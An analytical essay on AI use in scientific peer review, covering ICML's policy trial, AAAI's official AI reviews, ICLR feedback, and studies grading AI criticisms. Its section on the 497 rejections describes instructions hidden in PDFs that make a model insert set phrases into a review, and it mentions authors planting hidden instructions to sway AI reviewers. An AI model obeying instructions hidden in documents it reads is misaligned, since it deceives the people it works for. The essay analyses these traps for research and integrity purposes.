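The trial estimates the effect of assigning a rule, not the effect of using a model. Both groups used models, and the permissive rule lowered the share of human-written reviews by only 12.8 percentage points among randomized reviewers. If the rule could change scores only by changing whether reviewers used a model, the effect of using a model on a score would be the rule's effect divided by 0.128. The 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect on scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points, so the interval for a model's effect would run from about −0.5 to 0.55 points.

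This rough calculation takes the detector's figures as exact, but it shows how large an effect the result cannot rule out. Half a point is a lot when papers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The trial therefore does not contradict Emi's finding that ICLR reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. The trial is even less informative about reviews written entirely by a model, which both rules prohibited.

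Area chairs rated the quality of the reviews, but the trial did not test whether the reviews were correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's text may look better without being more accurate or useful.

Averages can also hide a loss of variety within one paper's reviews. Three reviewers who each give a paper a 3 for different reasons produce the same average as three who all object to the same missing experiment, but the authors and the area chair learn much less from the second group. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* uses a measure that can pick up this kind of difference. It converts each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then calculates how similar the reviews of the same paper are. On 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, the conference's own reviews had an average similarity of 0.811, and reviews that the researchers generated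 with AI reviewing systems had 0.882. (Two reviews with identical text would score 1.)

Kim and colleagues measured nothing comparable to the overlap at ICLR, but their figures contain one indirect hint about scores. If reviewers under the permissive rule had begun to give a paper the same score, their individual opinions would cancel out less and the papers' averages would spread further apart. The standard deviation of those averages was slightly smaller under the permissive rule (0.72, against 0.74 under the ban), although models could have hidden the effect by also narrowing the range of scores. Scores do not show whether reviewers made the same criticisms, since reviewers can agree on a score for different reasons. Researchers could use the same random assignment to compare how many criticisms reviewers shared on the papers moved to the ban and on those left under the permissive rule.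 That would be better evidence than the rise in overlap at ICLR.

### The 497 rejections

ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers to catch those who broke the ban. A person reading the paper would not normally see the instructions, but a model given the file would often follow them and include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The organizers searched the reviews for these phrases and checked every match by hand.

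*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports 795 such reviews by 506 people under the ban. ICML requires most submissions to supply an author as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were serving in that role. The conference rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

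The evidence against these reviewers was much stronger than a detector's score. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match across all the reviews written under the ban. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule, and the organizers say nobody who had strongly preferred the permissive policy was put under the ban. Nihar Shah, the conference's integrity chair, defended the method in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), saying that researchers were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

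The penalty also fell on co-authors, who may not have known what the reviewer was doing. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of a negligent reviewer's papers "regardless of the merit of the submission". This gives co-authors a reason to choose their reviewer carefully, but it also means the conference will reject some good research.

Ben Recht called the exercise a farce in an essay that Theory of Computing Report republished as *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). He argues that conferences have responded to an overloaded system by making it more burdensome and mechanical, which drives people to use models and turns reviewing into work that models are suited to. He also expects that next year reviewers will check papers for hidden text before uploading them.

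NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026 and also drew complaints. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper. Auer mainly objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, but his mistake suggests a more practical problem, which is that other reviewers may have penalized innocent authors and never found out. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to hold it against the paper.

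### Can conferences enforce a ban?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls ICML's two-policy arrangement impossible to enforce. The numbers mostly support this. The 506 people caught were fewer than one in twenty of the reviewers under the ban, but more than one in five survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% of respondents said they had used a model, but the same hidden text produced the telltale phrases in only 2.9% of reviews. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the file and paste the answer directly into the form.

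A ban can work without catching most of the people who break it. Among randomized reviewers, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by 13 percentage points, so some reviewers evidently complied. In the survey, 61.7% of reviewers who explained why they had not used a model cited the rules.

The permissive rule is harder to enforce. Saha and colleagues argue that no conference can enforce a rule that allows only polishing, because detectors make errors on polished reviews. Under a complete ban, those errors don't cause false accusations, since polishing also breaks the rule. ICML's organizers knew that allowing polishing would leave them with fewer detection tools, but about 70% of respondents in their surveys had said they were likely to polish reviews with a model.

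Some survey respondents concluded from these difficulties that a complete ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought that restrictions punished honest reviewers without stopping dishonest ones, and wanted conferences to judge the quality of reviews instead.

Many respondents suggested that conferences supply a model and log its use. NeurIPS is doing this in its experiment with volunteer reviewers. Because the experiment randomizes access to the model itself, it should reveal more than ICML's trial about how a model affects a review.

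### What reviewers would delegate

Most respondents favored limits close to those of the permissive rule. They were most willing to let reviewers use models to edit their own text, understand the paper and review related work. They gave much less support to using models to draft reviews, identify strengths and weaknesses, or assess originality and significance. Depending on the group, between 8.3% and 27.9% opposed using a model to assess any aspect of a paper.

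Area chairs were less keen than reviewers on using models to understand papers or check their correctness, but keener on using them to combine the views of several reviewers, which is an area chair's job. ICML gave them no specific guidance on models. Of the 160 who answered, 75 had used a model, and nearly half of those who described how said it was to combine reviews. A model can therefore influence the decision on a paper even if all the paper's reviewers obeyed the ban.

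The survey also asked whether ICML should try adding a clearly labeled review written entirely by a model. Some form of trial was supported by 53.9% of respondents and opposed by 29.9%. In an earlier survey of ICLR 2025 reviewers, 56% had not supported official AI reviews, but the ICML question offered a milder option. 31.7% of respondents chose that option, a service that authors could request. Only 22.2% wanted an AI review for every submission, as AAAI had provided for its 2026 conference.

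## AAAI-26: an official AI review for every paper

While ICML's organizers tried to limit how reviewers used models, AAAI openly commissioned reviews from one. For its 2026 conference, 22,977 main-track papers reached full review, and each received one review labeled as AI-generated. Biswas and colleagues built the system, which generated all the reviews in less than a day. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits, which came to under a dollar per paper.

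When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that the model would not replace any reviewer, score any paper or make any decision. The conference reviews papers in two phases. In the first, senior committee members could read the AI review alongside the human ones when deciding which papers to reject early. The remaining papers got more human reviewers, and their authors could reply to every review. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase had no chance to reply, even to correct a mistaken AI criticism.

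### How the system wrote a review

The system ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. In early tests, the model misread equations and tables in PDFs, so the team gave it each paper both as a PDF and as plain text with the mathematics written out as code.

The model then went through the paper five times with different instructions. The first pass covered what the team called the story: the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supported the main contribution. The second covered clarity and organization. In the third, the model examined the experiments, including baselines, datasets and statistics. In the fourth, it checked equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. It could write and run Python code in both the third and fourth passes. In the fifth, it searched the web for closely related work to judge the paper's significance. In each pass,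 the model also had the results of the earlier ones.

The model had instructions to disregard preprints in its web search. This protects authors from having to answer for unreviewed papers, but it excludes the newest competing work, which in machine learning usually appears first as a preprint.

GPT-5 next combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it. A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities. People read the reviews it flagged. They had also inspected output from the first 30% of papers before letting the system process the rest.

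This last check could not catch scientific mistakes because o4-mini did not see the papers, so the committee and the authors had to catch them. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answers the question of who is responsible for a wrong AI review by stating that humans make all the decisions.

The reviews did avoid inventing references, a well-known failing of models. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews through GPTZero's checking tool and looked up the ten it flagged. All ten works existed, and the only error was a wrong venue in one citation.

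### What authors and committee members thought

The team attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements about the review on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. AI reviews also scored about half a point higher for thoroughness and for suggestions on research design and presentation.

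The AI reviews did worse on overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). They were also better at finding errors, which is compatible with making more of them, since a reviewer who checks more things will find more real problems and raise more false alarms.

The averages for AI and human reviews come from different mixes of respondents. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and committee members supplied the rest. If both groups thought AI and human reviews equally good, but authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, the AI reviews would still average 0.18 points higher. This effect cannot plausibly explain the whole 0.67-point advantage in finding technical errors, since the two groups' ratings would have to differ by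 1.8 points.

Biswas and colleagues found that authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors had a reason to like the AI review, because it was the only one that did not score their paper. Its length may also have helped, as padding did in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment, although respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Only 2,009 responses were about AI reviews, so at most 9% of those reviews received a rating. Of these respondents, 53.9% found the AI review useful and 20.2% did not. Slightly more, 57.8%, said they had expected AI reviews to be useful.

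The committee members' answers suggest that the model and human reviewers catch different things. Of those asked about an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These answers give good reason to add an AI review but little reason to remove a human reviewer. Authors were less sure that the AI review added anything. Of them, 34.4% said it had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, and 37.6% said it had not.

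Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. They do not seem to have deferred to it much, although people are not always aware of what influences them.

In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Another was nitpicking. Researchers complained about the same weaknesses at ICLR. Some respondents also worried that authors would start tailoring papers to the model. Ratings and comments like these cannot establish whether a particular criticism was correct, because that requires experts to check criticisms one at a time.

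### Deliberately damaged papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the system could find planted errors. They had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, damage 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference whose source files were public, making one edit at a time, such as leaving out an important baseline. They kept an edit only if the model had correctly located the passage to change and the altered file still produced a readable paper. This gave them 783 damaged versions.

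The full system reviewed every version, and the team also generated reviews with a single prompt for comparison. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each review had identified the planted error and supported the point with a matching passage. Two people checked 40 of these verdicts and agreed that 39 were right. Two others examined 35 of the planted errors to see whether a reviewer should raise them.

| Type of planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled errors that both checkers thought worth raising |
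|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

With its extra steps, the full system found 63.9% of the errors, 21 percentage points more than a single prompt did. A single prompt is closer to what a hurried reviewer would use. The system was weakest on significance errors, partly because the final review dropped some that the model had already found. The significance pass alone caught 53.2% of the significance errors.

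The 63.9% detection rate is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. Both checkers considered only 22 of the 35 sampled errors worth raising, and the two types with the fewest such errors, presentation and significance, were also the types the system missed most often, so some of its misses may have been reasonable. But the benchmark does not penalize false alarms, so a review that objected to nearly everything could score well. The newsletter Scalene (2025) describes a different AI checker that researchers also tested for false alarms. It found 60% of planted errors, and about 83% of the mistakes it reported in published papers held up when people checked them. Biswas and colleagues also did not ask people to review the damaged papers, so the system's detection rate can't be compared with a human one.

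Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If an edit changes one passage of a sound paper, the rest of the paper may contradict it, and a careful reader can spot the mismatch. An author who misunderstands a method will usually repeat the mistake throughout the paper. The system could also search the web, where the unedited originals were available.

One OpenAI model invented the errors and another looked for them, so the test covers only mistakes that a model can invent. Mistakes that these models do not recognize would never appear among the 783, and those mistakes matter most when models also write the papers.

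### The case for official AI review

Supporters of AI review start from the shortage of reviewers. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026) report in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that journals frequently contact 30 or 40 people to find two reviewers for a paper. Isaac Kohane, who edits the medical journal NEJM AI, goes further in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*. He predicts that models will review better than a large majority of current reviewers, and that checks of accuracy and reproducibility, now the "passion project of a few", will become routine. The AAAI results make his predictions believable for finding technical errors but not for judging importance.

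Another argument for official AI reviews is that they are open. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses the term "shadow AI" for reviewers' and editors' undisclosed use of models, which no journal can supervise. Even ICML's ban did not stop reviewers from using models, so a conference without official AI reviews can expect to receive some that it doesn't know about. An official review is labeled, and the organizers choose the model, protect the authors' confidentiality and can study the results. But offering one does not stop reviewers from using models secretly.

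Supporters also value consistency. Authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, and some respondents saw the AI review as a safeguard against biased or dishonest reviewers. In August 2026, AAAI (2026) said it had received evidence that authors might be coordinating their bids for papers so that they could review each other's work. A model has no paper in the competition and cannot trade favors, but authors can try to manipulate it with hidden instructions, which is one reason the team kept its prompts secret. Consistency also has the drawback that Cortes and Lawrence described, since the system will repeat any bias across the whole conference.

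Lastly, an official AI review gives authors some protection against careless human reviewing. Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, complains that some reviews suggest the reviewer either did not read the paper or did not understand it. An author who got two reviews like that would still receive one detailed set of comments from the AI. This is a strong argument as long as human reviewers don't put in less effort because they know a model will do the checking. AAAI's pilot could not test for that, or for any effect on decisions, because every paper got an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

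### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR had run a trial with a comparison group a year earlier. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used a model to comment on reviews instead of writing them. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system could post private suggestions. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed out where the paper already answered a question, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It was designed not to add its own criticisms.

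Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted suggestions separately. Further copies merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or petty points and formatted the rest. The system posted the result only if it passed automated tests. In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama models. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

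Of the 18,946 reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The suggestions therefore prompted about 17 in 100 recipients to revise. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe reviewers in general.

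The feedback had little or no effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a limited form of delegation because the reviewer has already judged the paper and the model's feedback is only meant to make the explanation clearer. There is therefore less risk of every reviewer adopting the same opinion.

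### NEJM AI's fast track

NEJM AI gives models a much larger role. For selected papers, its editors decide within seven days, using one editor's review and two AI reviews. According to Zimmer and Bousquet, the models are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The editorial board discusses all three reviews, according to Scalene's report on a talk by Kohane in September 2025. The journal later published its prompts and the models' responses, so outsiders can examine the reasoning behind a decision far more closely than usual.

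Here the two AI reviews replace outside experts, whereas AAAI added its AI review to the human ones. Carmino de Souza, a professor at the University of Campinas in Brazil, argues that a journal should involve at least two human experts, as editors or reviewers, because one person often lacks either the subject knowledge or the methodological knowledge a paper requires. The board's discussion partly meets this objection, but two of the three reviews it starts from still come from models. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

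### AAAI's next edition

AAAI kept the AI reviews for its 2027 conference, with the same limits but a system revised based on the first pilot. AAAI now lists attempts to manipulate the system with hidden instructions as ethics violations, with penalties from rejection to bans of several years. Models also summarize the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. The 2026 questionnaires covered the reviews but not such summaries, so they provide little evidence on whether a summary might leave out a decisive objection.

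The most useful rule is that reviewers assigned to a paper can see its AI review only after submitting their own. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026) explains that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment first may repeat its mistakes and miss the same problems, in which case the editor learns less from having two of them. It suggests that showing the assessment to only one reviewer can be better than showing it to both. AAAI's rule prevents the official AI review from influencing reviewers' first opinions, but it doesn't prevent influence from models they consult privately.

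## Nature-family papers: 45 scientists grade human and AI criticisms

AAAI's pilot did not determine which of the AI reviews' criticisms were right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Seungone Kim, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists grade 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The grading took 469 hours.

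### Why matching human verdicts is a poor test

Researchers have mostly judged AI reviewers by whether their verdicts match people's. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for example, compares AI reviews with citations, conference decisions and reviewers' scores, and reports that current systems detect signals of a paper's quality with 66 to 83% accuracy.

Agreement with accept-or-reject decisions is especially easy to misread. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on 77.0% of papers. But they accepted only 22.7%, so a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with a committee about 77% of the time, as often as the two committees agreed with each other.

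A verdict also leaves out the reasons. One reviewer may reject a paper because of a broken proof, and another may reject it for lacking a comparison that it actually includes. A test based only on verdicts would score both reviewers the same.

### Grading one criticism at a time

The researchers chose papers whose reviews the journal had published and whose authors had posted the version they first submitted, so the models could read the same manuscript as the human reviewers. The team split the reports of up to three human reviewers per paper into separate criticisms. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each made at most five criticisms per paper. The models could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

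Each scientist graded criticisms of papers from their own subfield in three steps. They first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and marked it "not correct" if they had any doubt. They then rated each correct criticism as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism with the top grade at every step counts as "fully positive".

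One of Gemini's criticisms passed all three steps. A paper reported taking 800 sensor readings per second and analyzed signals of up to 400 cycles per second, but Gemini pointed out that the code supplied with the paper limited the device to about two readings per second. Two scientists independently graded the criticism as correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence. The code contradicted the paper, as anyone could check, and a device that slow could not have recorded the signals in the results.

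### The quality of a single review

After grading a paper, the scientist also picked its best and worst human reviewers. These are the averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
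| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 percentage points higher than the top-rated human on the papers that allow a direct comparison (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). Claude and Gemini also scored higher, but their leads could be due to chance. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude also supported their correct criticisms better.

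The models' instructions explain some of this. The researchers told them to report only significant problems and to back each one with quotations. Journal reviewers had no such instructions, and they often point out typos and make small requests. Authors may welcome these comments, but they lower the reviewer's score here. The top-rated human reviewers also wrote much more, and received 544 fully positive grades against 259 for GPT-5.2. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases.

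The design favors the humans in one way, because the scientist who graded the criticisms also chose the best human reviewer. A reviewer whose views the scientist shared was more likely both to be chosen and to receive high grades.

### The variety of a panel

An editor who can have only one reviewer should care most about the quality of that reviewer's criticisms, but when adding a third reviewer, the editor should ask what problems this person or model will find that the other two missed.

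One AI reviewer adds correct criticisms that a human panel misses. Of the AI criticisms, 26.0% were points that no human had raised, and 81.8% of these were correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms. The new ones were slightly less likely to get the top grade for significance.

A second AI reviewer adds less, because the models' criticisms tend to overlap. One study added deaths from extreme temperatures to deaths from COVID-19 as if the two were independent. All three models produced the objection that the pandemic itself could have made people more vulnerable to heat and cold.

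To measure this overlap, the researchers paired each criticism with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. They had GPT-5.4 decide whether the two made the same objection to the same part of the paper. For two AI reviewers, 21.0% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.1% for two humans. (The more detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%. The 3.1% leaves out the few human pairs that also cited the same evidence.)

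The researchers also report that a second human reviewer recovers 25.8% of the first one's criticisms. This is compatible with 3.1% because the two figures have different denominators. If two reviewers each make nine criticisms and have two in common, each has recovered 2/9, or 22%, of the other's list. But only two of the 81 possible pairs of criticisms match, which is 2.5%.

By the same arithmetic, comparing 21.0% for models with 3.1% for people exaggerates the difference. The AI reviews had about four criticisms each, so two reviews make only about 16 pairs, and a single match amounts to 6%. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each make 81 pairs, so a single match amounts to 1.2%. The human figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7.7% after the researchers corrected for GPT-5.4's mistakes. None of these percentages is comparable with Gusev's 21.3% overlap at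 ICLR, which has a different denominator.

The researchers' simulation of different panels gives a fairer comparison. It uses the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Criticisms that only one reviewer made | Of these, fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
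| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

On the all-AI panel, 24% of the criticisms were unique to one reviewer, compared with 45% on the all-human panel. The gap is still large, but it is closer to a factor of two than seven.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how many problems the second and third AI reviewers add. Each model made 4.2 criticisms per paper on average. Of the panel's 12.7 criticisms, 9.6 made a point that at least one other model also made. If no model repeated itself, those 9.6 cover between 3.2 distinct problems (if all three models raised each one) and 4.8 (if only two did). With the 3.1 criticisms that only one model made, the panel found between 6.3 and 7.9 distinct problems. The first reviewer found 4.2 of them, so the other two together added between 2.1 and 3.7, fewer than one reviewer finds alone. The same calculation for humans gives 8.6 problems from the first reviewer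 and roughly 8 to 10 more from the other two.

One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human criticisms, and three together raised 46.3%. If each model had found a random 26.9%, independently of the others, three would have reached 1 − (1 − 0.269)³, or 60.9%. Some of the shortfall arises because obvious problems are easy for every reviewer to find. Separating that effect from any blind spots the models share would require different experiments.

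The researchers recommend different panels depending on what an editor wants. They suggest replacing one of three human reviewers with a model to keep as much useful feedback as three humans give. In their simulation, this left the number of unique, fully positive criticisms at 3.9. They suggest one human and two models to save editors and authors time, and three models to produce a short list of reliable criticisms. In both cases, a further model would filter out weak criticisms. Counting only unique criticisms puts the all-AI panel at a disadvantage because it excludes any good criticism that two reviewers both made. Editors may also value such agreement as a sign that a problem matters, though less if the models merely share habits.

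### What the models got wrong

The scientists could add comments, and the researchers sorted 260 of these into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing what is normal in a subfield. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an ecology paper based global projections on weak models, whose factors of interest explained 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. Explaining 36% is impressive in that field, and the scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!"

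In another 37 comments, a model reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude reported that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper gives the correction in an equation and several lines of text. The researchers attribute such mistakes to the amount of material, since an agent that has read more than it can hold in memory will summarize the earlier parts and lose details. That cannot be the only cause. Gemini also reported that a paper on magnetic resonance imaging did not describe its methods, apparently because the description had no heading of its own.

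The models also inflated minor points. Complaints about harsh or unrealistic demands account for 46 of the comments. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticized a paper for reporting Coulombic efficiencies above 100%. Coulombic efficiency is the ratio of the charge a battery gives back to the charge put into it, so a value above 100% looks impossible, but battery researchers know that small measurement errors produce such values. Two scientists graded the criticism as correct but not significant, so it failed at the second step.

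These are mostly misjudgments of how much a problem matters, and an editor who knows the field could discount them. The same thoroughness also turned up problems that people rarely look for. In the code for a study of protein interactions, GPT-5.2 found that the authors had used their test data to choose the best version of their model, which makes the reported accuracy unreliable. A scientist who graded a different paper admitted that they did not regularly check code because it takes too long.

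### How far to trust the grades

A second scientist independently graded the criticisms of 27 papers. The two graders agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on evidence 88.0% and on significance 59.9%. But graders marked most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance alone. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one grader called incorrect, only 36 were called incorrect by both.

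"Incorrect" often meant that the scientist disagreed with a judgement. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reused the grades to study factual errors, meaning statements about a paper that the paper does not support. It found such errors in only 2.5% of the human and AI comments it took from the Nature-family study. GPT-5.5 sorted the errors of fact from errors of judgement, and two of the researchers checked 178 of its decisions. Models are not yet good at catching factual errors. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, GPT-5.5 rated the faulty one as more suspect 67.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

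The choice of papers limits the results as well. Journals eventually published all 82, so the study cannot show whether an AI reviewer would recognize a paper that deserves rejection. Some of the papers were several years old, and Claude criticized one from 2022 by citing a 2024 study that no reviewer could have known about at the time.

A harder problem is that the graders may share the human reviewers' blind spots. They graded only criticisms that reviewers had made, so the data don't include errors that every reviewer missed. A grader who accepts a mistaken assumption of their field would also mark a valid objection to it as wrong. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper withheld details an outsider would need to reproduce its result. The grader called this irrelevant because CERN, the physics laboratory, keeps such material internal. The researchers count the criticism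 as a weakness of the model, but it could also be a fair objection to the practice.

### Later models

The researchers built PeerReview Bench from 78 of the papers to avoid repeating 469 hours of grading for every new model. Precision is the share of a model's criticisms that an AI grader considers fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the model also makes. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

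| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

In each of these three families the newer model scored lower, though the two Claude models were practically tied. This does not mean that the newer models understand papers less well, because recall depends heavily on how many criticisms a model makes. When the researchers raised the limit from five criticisms to 15, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 score to 58.6%. Its precision also rose slightly, which suggests that the quality of its criticisms did not depend on the limit of five.

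The AI grader is a weak point of the benchmark. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, but the AI grader passed 88.9% of the criticisms in a new set of GPT-5.2 reviews. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were much closer, at 50.2% and 53.4%. The researchers warn that a grader may treat models from its own family differently. In their tests, AI graders agreed with each other about significance at least 85% of the time, but with the scientists only 54 to 65%. As a grader, GPT-5.4 rejected Gemini's criticism of the 800 readings per second on the grounds that the authors might have used different code.

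Tests with planted errors can be scored without expert opinion about what counts as a good criticism. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Gemini's share rose to 37.3% while GPT-5.5's barely changed, so a low score may partly reflect the prompt. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies of the papers without planted errors.

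Even a low rate of false alarms can spoil many reviews, because each review makes several claims. In *SciReview*, a benchmark with errors that experts planted, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. Its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm failed the whole review.

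## Rewriting papers to raise the scores AI reviewers give

Tests of AI reviewers mostly use papers written for human readers. Once authors know that a model will judge their work, they can write for the model instead. Joachim Baumann and colleagues studied this problem in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper presented at ICML 2026. They argue that today's models should not write reviews because they fail two conditions. An automated system must preserve the variety of perspectives that several experts bring, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

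### How alike the reviews are

Baumann and colleagues measured how varied the reviews were using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of them. This similarity is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The within-paper measure averages it over every pair of reviews that one paper received. The across-paper measure averages it over pairs of reviews of different papers, so it is high if reviewers write much the same thing whatever they have read. Within-paper figures are naturally higher because all the reviews describe the same work.

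| Comparison | AI reviews | ICLR's other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers, real ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.486 | 0.467 |
| Different papers, simulation | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.470 |
| Same paper, simulation | 0.882 | 0.811 |

The first row covers all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, divided according to Pangram's labels. AI reviews are slightly more alike than the other reviews. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. AI reviews also tend to be longer, and the gap halves among reviews of similar length, where the similarity is 0.480 for AI reviews and 0.471 for the others. However, the comparison group includes reviews that people wrote with some help from a model, which could hide part of the difference.

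In the simulation, the researchers generated their own reviews of 60 papers, and the across-paper gap was four to nine times as large as in the ICLR reviews. The simulation used two models with a single prompt and a fixed format, while ICLR's reviewers presumably used many prompts and sometimes added their own notes. Claude's simulated reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrase in a sample of real AI-labeled reviews appeared in 0.8% of them. A conference that ran one official system on every submission would resemble the simulation more than ICLR.

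Neither measure shows whether two reviewers raised the same problem. Gusev, who counts shared criticisms instead, objects that measuring the similarity of whole reviews mixes wording with content. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a partial check, repeated the within-paper comparison using only the weaknesses and questions. The gap widened to 0.835 against 0.658, so stock phrases in the summaries did not cause the result, but two reviews could still list different weaknesses in similar language.

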